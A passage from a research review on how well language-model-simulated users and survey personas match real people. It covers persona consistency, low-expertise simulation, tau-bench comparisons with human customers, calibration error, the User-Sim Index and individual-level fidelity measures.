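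Each participant has a short persona, six traits each set to low, medium or high, and 200 generated memories. When the interviewer asks a question, a program retrieves the five most relevant memories, with random errors that depend on how good the participant's memory is supposed to be. An assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then writes the answer. Its long prompt forbids several typical assistant habits, including lists, balanced opinions and hopeful endings.

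Three experienced qualitative researchers read 100 six-turn excerpts, half of them from interviews with real people. They rated the simulated participants an average of 3.51 out of 4 for realism and the real ones 3.34, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The study could easily have missed a modest difference, because it used only 50 excerpts of each kind and both averages were near the top of the scale. Still, the result shows that a heavily prompted assistant can pass for a person in a six-turn excerpt.

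The judges also rated each trait. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Trait | Judges with one another | Judges with the assigned level |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Knowledge | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Understanding of the questions | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Willingness to disclose | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Self-reflection | 0.56 | 0.50 |
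| Memory | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The judges could tell moderately well how much participants knew, but mostly couldn't tell how good their memories were. Ivey and colleagues explain that judges couldn't see which memories the program had failed to retrieve. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that poor memory hardly showed in these excerpts. If "forgetful" participants gave an interviewer lower ratings, we would have little evidence that they had behaved forgetfully.

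As with the StarCraft cards, good recovery may show only that the model followed its instructions. A participant with low knowledge is instructed to speak in general terms, rely on hearsay, and deflect or speculate when pressed, but real people who know little about a subject may not talk that way.

Ivey and colleagues therefore also ran interviews with 450 real people, using five AI interviewers on three topics. Across the 15 combinations of interviewer and topic, the simulated and human results had an average correlation of 0.86 over 12 measures, such as how many planned topics the interview covered. The correlations were lower for participants' overall experience (0.67) and comfort (0.60). One reason was that simulated participants who disliked a question tended to say so, while real people often kept quiet and complained in the survey afterwards. The choice of model to play the participants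 made little difference above a certain size. A model with 4 billion parameters had an average correlation of 0.83, close to that of much larger models, but one with 0.8 billion had only 0.62.

Specialists can judge a simulated user by talking to it themselves. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) simulates psychotherapy patients by mapping how a patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. For instance, anxiety might lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, which leaves them isolated and more anxious. One model draws the map from the patient's profile and another plays the patient. Training favours conversations from which the first model can reconstruct the map.

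Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and, on average, rated SimAI higher than competing simulators for authenticity, realistic help-seeking and usefulness in training. Their ratings are better evidence than a language model's, but comparing simulators with each other can't show how closely the best one resembles a real patient.

An automatic judge scored how closely simulated patients agreed with their profiles, on a scale from 0 to 1. SimAI scored 0.941 and a competitor, Roleplay-DOH, scored 0.994. But SimAI produced more varied patients from the same short profile, so an evaluator who chose between the two only on agreement with the profile would have picked the less varied simulator.

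### Whether different kinds of answer agree

A persona might call itself assertive in a questionnaire and then accept whatever a customer-service agent offers. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, look for such contradictions by measuring six traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and emotional volatility, in three ways:

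- The persona rates itself on 18 statements. It does so five times, with the statements in a different order each time, and the researchers take the median score for each trait.
- It chooses what to do in 30 everyday situations. Each option has a fixed score, so no judge is needed.
- It answers 18 open questions about how it has behaved, and a language-model judge scores the answers.

The researchers then correlate the self-ratings with the other two sets of scores. Scores can correlate highly without being equal. If a persona rates itself 2, 3 and 4 on three traits and its choices earn 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every choice score is a point higher than the self-rating. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a *concordance* coefficient, which penalises such shifts and would be about 0.57 here.

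The researchers tested 75 well-known people and fictional characters, plus personas derived from 200 chatbot conversations. Depending on the source of the personas, the average correlation with the self-ratings was 0.69 to 0.80 for the situations and 0.59 to 0.71 for the open answers. Concordance was lower, at 0.61 to 0.75 for the situations and 0.42 to 0.59 for the open answers. The personas mostly had the same strong and weak traits in the self-ratings, situations and open answers, but the strength of a trait depended on the format.

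This kind of consistency doesn't establish that a persona resembles the person it is meant to portray. For the 75 well-known figures, Zhang and colleagues compared the results with trait scores from public votes. When the persona consisted only of dialogue, its behaviour correlated with its own self-ratings at 0.65 to 0.78, depending on the model, but with the public's scores at only 0.47 to 0.55. The votes are a rough standard, which lowers the second correlation. The first may be too high because the same model supplied both the self-ratings and the behaviour, and a general habit of that model could make them agree. However, each persona's behaviour matched its own self-ratings better than those of other personas, so the agreement was not entirely due to such a habit.

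Summarising a conversation into a profile usually made the persona more consistent than giving the model the raw conversation. The summary may have made the person's traits easier to find, or it may have removed the details that made the person complicated, leaving a simpler character that is easier to play consistently. Real people are often inconsistent, and someone who calls herself patient may still lose her temper. No real people completed all three instruments, so there is no figure for how consistent a realistic persona should be.

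### Whether the trait lasts

A persona can pass both checks and still lose its character later in the conversation. There is little evidence on this. The multiple-choice test by Naous and colleagues examined a single follow-up message, and the judges in InterviewPlayground read six turns at a time. Li and colleagues came closer to testing it by scoring SimAI's patients separately at each stage of a structured interview. But each stage covered a different subject, so a change in score might reflect the subject rather than the length of the conversation.

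A direct test would have blind judges score the same trait near the beginning, middle and end of the conversation. The evaluator would also have to tell whether the persona is fading or reacting reasonably. In InterviewPlayground, one interviewer kept repeating itself, and both real and simulated participants became irritated. It is realistic for a patient person to lose patience after the sixth identical question. To separate the two, the evaluator could give a patient and an impatient persona the same scripted replies and check whether they still differ at the last turn. If both end up equally polite whatever the script, the model has probably slipped back into the assistant's usual manner.

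### Low expertise

Ignorance is especially hard to check, because a model can describe itself as a beginner and still answer like someone with some experience. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, used a Korean survey of 6,245 adults to measure this problem. The survey asked how well people could do 14 tasks without help, such as sending a file or removing malware. Half the tasks were on a computer and half on a mobile device, and the four possible answers ranged from "not at all" to "very much".

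Song and Hong selected 1,300 synthetic personas with the same mix of age, education, region and sex as the Korean population, and had an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, answer for them. To compare personas with people, they used a *Rasch model*, which places people and questions on one scale. For a person with skill θ and a question with difficulty δ, the odds of choosing one answer rather than the answer just below it are given by

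ln( P(higher answer) / P(lower answer) ) = θ − δ − τ,

where τ is a threshold for that pair of answers. Sending a file from a computer has a difficulty of −0.83, and the threshold between "not at all" and "not really" is −3.59. Someone with a skill of −4.42 is therefore equally likely to give either answer. Song and Hong estimated these difficulties and thresholds from the real people and then held them fixed while scoring the personas.

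| Computer skills | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill on the human scale | 0.31 | 2.72 |
| Standard deviation of skill | 3.97 | 2.44 |
| "Not at all" as a share of answers | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Answered "not at all" to all seven questions | 14.2% | 0% |

The personas were too skilled and too alike. Of people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86% answered "not at all" to every computer question, but none of the matching personas did. The persona descriptions were part of the problem, since only one of the 59 in this group mentioned limited ability.

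Song and Hong then tried three remedies. Removing the original prompt's instruction not to guess from stereotypes left "not at all" at 0.2% of computer answers. Reversing the order of the answers raised it only to 0.4%. Adding facts about devices and Internet use, taken from real people of the same age, sex, region and education, raised it to 1.25%, still far below the human rate.

Twenty-five of the personas with added facts had not used the Internet in the past month, according to their descriptions. They chose "not at all" for 17% of the computer questions and "not really" for 75%. Among the 374 real people who reported the same thing, "not at all" made up 78% of answers. This comparison was exploratory and used few personas, and Song and Hong didn't match the two groups on other characteristics. But the gap is very large, and missing information can't fully explain it, because the descriptions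 explicitly included the lack of Internet use.

The answers were also too predictable. The researchers had 200 of the personas answer the questions three times, and each persona's estimated skill varied only about a third as much as the human model implied. More repetitions would therefore not have produced the missing beginners.

### Why Cronbach's alpha missed the problem

A researcher who relied on the usual check of a questionnaire would have noticed nothing wrong. *Cronbach's alpha* measures *internal consistency*, the extent to which answers to a set of questions rise and fall together. It is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. For k questions,

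α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ_T²),

where σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to question i (the square of their standard deviation) and σ_T² is the variance of people's total scores. If people who score high on one question also score high on the others, the totals vary a great deal compared with the separate questions, and alpha approaches 1.

Alpha depends on the ratio of these variances, so it can stay the same when both shrink. If four people answer seven questions, and one gives all 1s, one all 2s, one all 3s and one all 4s, alpha is exactly 1. Removing the two people with the lowest scores shrinks the variances, but the total score's variance is still 49 times that of a single question, so alpha is still 1, even though no one with low skill remains in the group.

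Much the same thing happened in the survey. For the computer questions, the summed variances of the personas' answers were 45% of the human figure, and the variance of their total scores was 41% of the human figure. Alpha was 0.944 for the personas and 0.965 for the people. For the mobile questions, alpha was nearly identical, at 0.937 and 0.938.

The error would have misled a survey designer who had only the simulated answers. Seeing that almost nobody chose "not at all", the designer would have merged it with "not really". When Song and Hong made that change to the real answers to the computer questions, the share of people with the lowest possible score rose from 13.7% to 25.8%, so the survey could no longer distinguish between many of the less skilled people. They recommend reporting how often respondents use each answer and how many give the lowest or highest answer throughout, and either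 figure would reveal this error.

The study covers one model and one self-report survey, and other models may do better. But the same fault would distort a test of an AI assistant, because a simulated beginner with middling skills would follow instructions that leave a real beginner stuck, making the assistant seem easier to use than it is. Before the test, an evaluator could give the simulated beginners a short quiz or a simple task that real beginners often fail, and compare the failure rates. If nearly all the simulated beginners succeed, they don't represent novices, even if the card describes them that way.

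## Comparing conversations and task success with those of real users

A persona can match its card perfectly and still make an agent's task easier or harder than a real customer would. The direct way to check is to replace the simulated customers with people and keep the agent, tasks and scoring the same. Two teams did this with tau-bench in 2026, and in both studies the agent's success rate with people differed from its rate with simulated customers. An earlier study of tutoring and document writing compared how simulated users and people ranked AI assistants, with more encouraging results.

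### Retail tasks with customers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues found the 9-point swing by running all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four user models, keeping GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's average success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

Newer models may have seen the published tasks in training, which Seshadri and colleagues could not separate from differences in ability.

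The size of this effect varies between benchmarks. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), changing the user model from Claude Sonnet to GPT-5.4 lowered the average task score from 0.32 to 0.21. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and consult a user, the agent's two success measures varied little across user models, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points. A team can check how much its own results depend on the user model by repeating its test with a second one.

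To compare simulated users with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 of the retail tasks. They grouped tasks by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs when it played both customer and agent, and took three from each of the six levels, from 0% to 100%. They also removed names and personality cues from the instructions so that people and models started from the same neutral description. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each carried out four tasks in a chat window. They were divided into nine groups by country and, within the United States, by dialect and age. Most groups had about 40 people.

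The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with US participants and 50.0% of those with simulated customers on the same tasks. Results for particular tasks can be far apart even when the averages are close.

### Calibration error

To measure such differences, Seshadri and colleagues adapted *expected calibration error* (ECE), a statistic that normally compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Their version is

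ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

Suppose a shop tests its agent on 50 easy and 50 hard requests. On the easy ones, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with simulated customers and 70% with real ones. On the hard ones, it succeeds 10% of the time with simulated customers and 30% with real ones. The average success rate is 50% with both groups of customers, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 percentage points.

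The error for US participants was 15.1 points. The gaps were largest on two groups of tasks. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had never succeeded, so simulated customers are not always an easy test. One of these tasks was to replace a 500 ml water bottle with a 1,000 ml one like the bottle in another order. People succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time.

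The way the tasks were sorted exaggerates the gap at the extremes. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to assign the difficulty levels and to calculate the simulated success rates. A task on which simulated customers succeed 30% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing in all five runs and so being counted as a 0% task. Even a perfect simulator would therefore seem to underestimate real users' success at the lowest level and overestimate it at the highest. Calculating the success rates from new runs after the sorting would have removed this effect. The effect probably doesn't explain the whole 30.8-point gap, but with only three tasks at each level, the exact pattern deserves little confidence.

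### Differences between groups of people

Roughly half the US participants were White and described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English (SAE). The others were Black and described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent was considerably less successful with the second group, and the simulated customers predicted its results less accurately for that group.

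| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, with the estimated odds of success about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers as for AAVE speakers. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rate was 52.1% for SAE speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, though the older AAVE group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

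The study doesn't establish why the agent did worse. With AAVE speakers it more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details (39.0% of tasks against 25.2%), which is consistent with it misunderstanding what they wrote. But race and dialect overlapped in this sample, and the study didn't test the same request in two dialects. A developer who tested the agent only on simulated customers would have seen a single figure near 50% and no sign that the agent did worse with AAVE speakers.

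### How simulated customers behave differently

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 language models in the role of the customer. The people covered all 165 original tau-bench tasks, with three people for each task. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

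They compared the customers' messages on four dimensions:

- *Communication style* covers features such as length and politeness. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, against 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages were three words or shorter, against 29.0% for people.
- *Information pattern* is how much a customer reveals and how early. Simulated customers tended to give their details at the start, while people waited for the agent to ask.
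- *Clarification* covers questions and expressions of certainty or doubt. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, twice the human rate.
- *Error reaction* covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. GPT-4o proposed an alternative in 19.1% of messages, against 8.4% for people, who were more likely to complain.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed a name and postcode without a verb, said "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, confirmed which item and refund method it wanted, thanked the agent, and finished in three turns.

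Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for the agent. This is a sensible explanation for the higher success rates, but they didn't vary the behaviours one at a time to see which mattered. The error-reaction measure is also rough, because it counts certain words and phrases whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and the agent alone for 24.5%. For simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. Simulated customers seem to follow their instructions more closely, so more of the remaining errors are the agent's. A developer who studied only simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy when real customers mostly needed it to notice that they had forgotten part of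 their request.

However, simulated customers make mistakes that the success rate may not reveal. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, found that the simulated user had broken its own instructions in nearly a quarter of the tau-bench runs that counted as successes.

Success rates with simulated users can also be unrealistically low. When UserLM or any of three other models specialised for simulating people played the tau-bench customer, the agent succeeded less often than it did with real participants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following a complicated role. UserLM put nearly twice as many names, order numbers and other identifiers into each message as people did, and it opened some conversations by introducing itself as a customer-service agent.

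### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine their measurements into a single score from 0 to 100, the *User-Sim Index* (USI):

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

D1 to D4 are the four behavioural dimensions. Each is an average over several features, and the score for one feature is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulated customers' figure and H the human one. For GPT-4o's politeness this gives 200 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Equal figures give 100. ECE is the calibration error as a fraction, and Eval is 100 × (1 − MAE), where MAE is the average absolute difference between simulated and human survey ratings as a fraction of the scale.

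The best simulator was the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1. The human column compares the three groups of participants with one another.

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern (D2) | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification (D3) | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction (D4) | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Success rates, 100(1 − ECE) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings (Eval) | 74.3 | 97.4 |
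| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Most of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7 comes from style and ratings. On success rates, the best simulators came close to the human figure, which is below 100 because two groups of people also differ by chance. A calibration error of 0.10 is therefore less alarming than it would be if the error between two groups of people were always 0.

The choice of components matters a great deal to anyone using the index to pick a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of the 31 models, at 0.081, the same as for people compared with one another, but its index was only 60.3 because its conversations were so unlike human ones. Calibration error alone is a better guide than the index for teams estimating success rates, while those studying how an agent handles rude or confused customers need the behavioural scores.

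The index also heavily penalises small differences in rare behaviours. If people ask a clarifying question in 0.8% of their messages and a simulator never does, the simulator scores 0 on that feature, even though the difference would affect few agents.

A model's general ability predicted its score poorly. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test on five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the ranking was largely the same, though they had no human conversations with that agent.

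### Ratings after the conversation

Both the participants and the models also completed a survey about the agent. The team looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was close to the average. On a three-point question about whether the agent felt human-like, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's, or 55% of the scale. Its overall ratings of the agent were higher by 18% of the scale, and its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also higher. Its ratings were slightly lower than people's only on whether the agent had completed the task.

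The ratings were of the same conversations, so a more agreeable simulated customer can't explain the difference. Part of the gap in human-likeness may come from the interface, which showed participants some of the agent's intermediate steps and tool use. Several participants found these wordy. The human score of 97.4 for agreement on ratings also looks too high for individuals, whose ratings would have to differ by less than 3% of the scale on average. The score may reflect group averages, in which case the table makes the models' ratings look worse than they were.

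People also disagreed with the database check. Of the conversations the benchmark scored as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful. Of those it scored as successes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that the check misses much of what customers care about, including the difference between completing a request and correctly refusing one. That is true, but some participants, like Maureen with her promised refund, may have been satisfied with a change the agent got wrong. The known faults in the original tasks must also account for some of the disagreement.

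### Attempts to fix the behaviour by prompting

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make simulated customers less polite and less forthcoming by changing the prompt. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration when the agent made mistakes.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
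| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customers became less polite and held back a little more, as instructed. But they also became too uncertain, and less emotional even though the prompt asked for frustration. The agent's success rate with them moved further from its success rate with real users. This test used only one prompt on one small model, so it doesn't settle whether prompting can work.

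Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. When they told simulated customers to use polite phrases at most once or twice, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and rose by 2.4 for SAE speakers. When they gave the customers a typical first name and a city from each country, the error fell by 7.9 points for India and rose by 8.6 for Kenya. With 18 tasks, some of these changes are probably noise. The politeness instruction alone changed the difficulty level of 11 of the 18 tasks.

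### Tutoring and document writing

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of comparison and reports the strongest results in favour of simulated users. Its dataset contains 909 conversations between 107 online workers and nine AI assistants. In 450 of them the worker got help with a mathematics problem, and in the other 459 the worker wrote an email, a blog post or a creative piece. The workers chose their own problem or topic and afterwards rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

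Dou and colleagues then had GPT-4o read each conversation and write a profile of the user. Depending on the version, the profile described what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote and how they interacted. GPT-4o used the profile to play that user in a new conversation with the same assistant. A separate GPT-4o rater, not the simulated user, scored the new conversation.

They compared the simulated and human ratings with *Spearman's rank correlation*, which depends only on the order of the scores. For n items without ties,

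ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If simulated users put nine assistants in the human order except for two pairs of neighbours that swap places, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.97.

The headline correlations were 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for document writing. They refer to 27 groups of conversations, one for each combination of an assistant with a difficulty level or document type. The correlations for single conversations and for whole assistants were quite different:

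| What the correlation compares | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, best profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 9 assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Simulated users were poor at predicting how a particular person would rate a particular conversation. People would be poor at this too, since 41.9% of pairs of workers who used the same assistant for the same writing topic gave ratings more than a point apart. Averaging over a group removes much of this variation.

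For tutoring, simulated users ranked the nine assistants in almost the same order as real users did, even without a profile. For writing, they could identify a bad assistant but not choose between several good ones. Their ranking was poor even with a profile, mainly because seven of the nine assistants had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so a tiny change could move any of them several places. The Pearson correlation over the same nine assistants was still 0.93, because it reflects the size of the differences, and both real and simulated users rated one assistant much lower than the rest.

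Profiles made the simulated students' messages more realistic, at least in length. Their messages were about 90 words long without a profile and 24 with the best one, compared with 16 for people. A simulated conversation cost cents, while one with a person cost more than five dollars.

Two features of the method probably inflate the headline figures. Dou and colleagues tried about ten versions of the simulator and chose the best for each task using the same conversations they used to calculate the correlation. Each profile also came from the real conversation that the simulated one had to match. If a bad tutor left a student confused, the profile could describe the student as confused, and the simulated student would then struggle with the same tutor. A developer testing a new assistant has no such conversations from which to build profiles.

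### Later tests

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test of whether these results carry over. The study used 351 sessions in which people had worked with an AI agent on things they actually wanted, such as web apps, games and design files. Six simulators replayed the sessions with nine agents. The researchers ranked the agents by how often the simulated users accepted or rejected their work, and compared this ranking with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

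The SimulatorArena method agreed best with the human ranking. Its *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.67. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so about 30 were in the same order and 6 in the opposite order. The best of the other simulators reached 0.44, or about 26 pairs in the same order and 10 in the opposite order. A language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so the human ranking depends partly on how that model labelled what people wrote.

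No simulator was best at everything. A new one using Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the overall behaviour of real users but was worse at ranking agents. Phan, Huynh and colleagues' *MIMESIS* (2026), a model trained to simulate users, showed a sharper contrast. Its calibration error on tau-bench was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5, but in the test by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues it had the lowest score of the six simulators for ranking agents. It was given only a goal and the agent's text, which may have put it at a disadvantage when the agent's actual output was a file.

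The same team tested the measures by planting ten faults in a simulator, such as making it approve broken work, favour one agent or pursue a different goal. The behavioural index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. The measures from SimulatorArena detected six, and the team's own new measures detected all ten, though the team had also designed the test, which made it easier to pass. One fault cut conversations short, which made the simulator look more human because its conversations were normally longer on average than those of real users.

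An example from unaltered runs shows what such measures can miss. A simulated user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, while another supplied only text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Its messages sounded natural enough but would have been useless for comparing the two agents.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reached a similar conclusion using 483 of the human conversations from the tau-bench study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. Simulators that wrote most like people did not necessarily reproduce the agent's successes and failures. Their method, which turns a real conversation into a list of numbers and then into instructions for the user model, reproduced success rates and types of failure better than the other persona methods they tried. In the main test, however,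 the method started from the completed human conversation, and their safeguards against passing on clues about the outcome were only partial.

Simulated users also differ from real ones outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing. Every simulator left out some common human behaviours and added others that real users did not show. Combining two complementary simulators closed only part of the gap.

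### Why rankings can survive when success rates don't

The results of SimulatorArena and the two tau-bench studies conflict less than they first seem to. Each tau-bench study used only one agent with its human participants, so it could measure how far the agent's success rate with simulated customers was from its rate with people, but not whether simulated customers would rank several agents correctly. SimulatorArena tested ranking, but on different tasks and mostly with ratings instead of a database check.

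Ranking systems is easier than estimating their success rates because an error that affects every system equally doesn't change their order. If two agents succeed with 50% and 60% of real customers, and with 64% and 74% of simulated ones, the simulation overestimates both rates by 14 percentage points but still ranks the agents correctly.

The error becomes a problem when it depends on the agent, so a simulator is least trustworthy for comparing agents that differ in how they handle the behaviour it gets wrong. Suppose version A of the shop's refund agent is good at drawing details out of vague customers, while version B waits for customers to offer them. Maureen's simulated counterparts supply the order number, the fault and the refund method in their first message, so both versions do equally well and the shop sees no reason to prefer A.

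The two tau-bench studies also agree more than their summaries suggest. Both found that, on average, the agent did better with simulated customers than with people in the United States. Seshadri and colleagues gave each difficulty level equal weight, which made the hardest tasks more prominent, and on those the agent did worse with simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used every task and a stronger agent. Neither study supports subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated success rate.

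### What the human participants can't represent

The people in the tau-bench studies were also playing a role. A real customer with a broken kettle knows what she bought, wants her money back and will probably notice if the agent forgets the refund, whereas a participant following instructions on a panel has no money at stake and may overlook a sentence. Such oversights probably caused some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on customers. Real customers could do better because they have a stake in the outcome, or worse because they may not know exactly what they want. The 63.6% success rate is a better comparison than another simulation, but a shop shouldn't expect the same rate with its own customers.

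Quality control may have made the participants more uniform. Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that people had followed their roles and answered the survey thoughtfully. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. Real customers aren't screened this way, and some of those who would be rejected are the ones an agent most needs to handle.

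Zhou, Hsu and colleagues studied users with real goals, but each user had worked with only one agent on a given project, so nobody knows how the same person would have reacted to the other eight agents.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones. The results from people can also be used to correct the simulated results statistically. A shop with an agent already in use has an even better starting point, because it can give simulated customers the same requests that real customers have made and compare the refunds each group received. If the current version does much better with simulated customers, the shop has no good reason to trust the simulated success rate for the next version.

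## Comparing persona ratings with human ratings

The simulated customers in the tau-bench study rated the agent more generously overall than people did. If a shop knew the size of this gap, subtracting it would make the average rating match the human average, but the ratings could still differ from human ones in other ways.

### Averages, spread and individuals

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates three things that simulated answers can get right. *Item-mean fidelity* requires the average simulated answer to each question to match the human average. *Distributional fidelity* also requires the answers to spread around that average as people's answers do. *Individual fidelity* requires each simulated answer to follow the particular person it stands for.

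In an invented example, four people rate an AI assistant from 1 to 5 for ease of use and for trust. Two panels of personas based on these people answer the same questions.

| | Ease: people | Ease: flat panel | Ease: shuffled panel | Trust: people | Trust: flat panel | Trust: shuffled panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
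| Dev | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Mean** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Standard deviation** | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The flat panel gets both averages right and nothing else. The shuffled panel also gets the spread right, because it contains exactly the human ratings, but it assigns half of them to the wrong people. Neither panel would help a designer learn why Chloe found the assistant harder than Ana did.

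The usual accuracy measures don't show this. Both panels miss the human rating by one point on average, a quarter of the scale's length, so a study could report 75% accuracy for each. The flat panel's ratings correlate with the human ratings at 0.71 across all eight answers, but only because people rated ease higher than trust.

Ahn and colleagues therefore subtract each question's human average before comparing. For person p and question i, with human answer z, simulated answer ẑ and human average z̄ᵢ, their measure is

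R² = [ correlation of (z_pi − z̄ᵢ) with (ẑ_pi − z̄ᵢ) ]².

The score measures how much of the variation between people the simulation captures. The shuffled panel scores 0, and the flat panel has no score because its deviations do not vary.

Few studies compare simulated answers with those of individual people. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, 52 of which were empirical and favourable to simulated respondents. Of these, 35 checked only averages or similar group results, 11 checked the spread of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions. None of the six reported how accurate it would have been to predict the human average for everyone. The researchers added some of the papers by hand, so these counts don't describe the whole field.

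### Results from four datasets

Ahn and colleagues then applied their measure to four public datasets. Twin-2K-500 contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people, and in the Megastudy, members of the same pool answered new questions. SocSci210 combines 210 social science experiments, and ANES is an American election survey.

| Dataset and model | Spread relative to people | Individual variation explained | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the human average |
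|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| SocSci210, a model trained on human answers | 0.49 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 0.99 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |

The spread column gives the median ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the human one. For SocSci210, it leaves out the 28 of 556 outcomes where the model gave every participant the same answer, so the median across all outcomes would be slightly lower. The ANES result comes from GPT-3, the only base model in the table. GPT-3 may have escaped the narrowing that assistant training causes, but the result covers only four questions, which is too few to tell.

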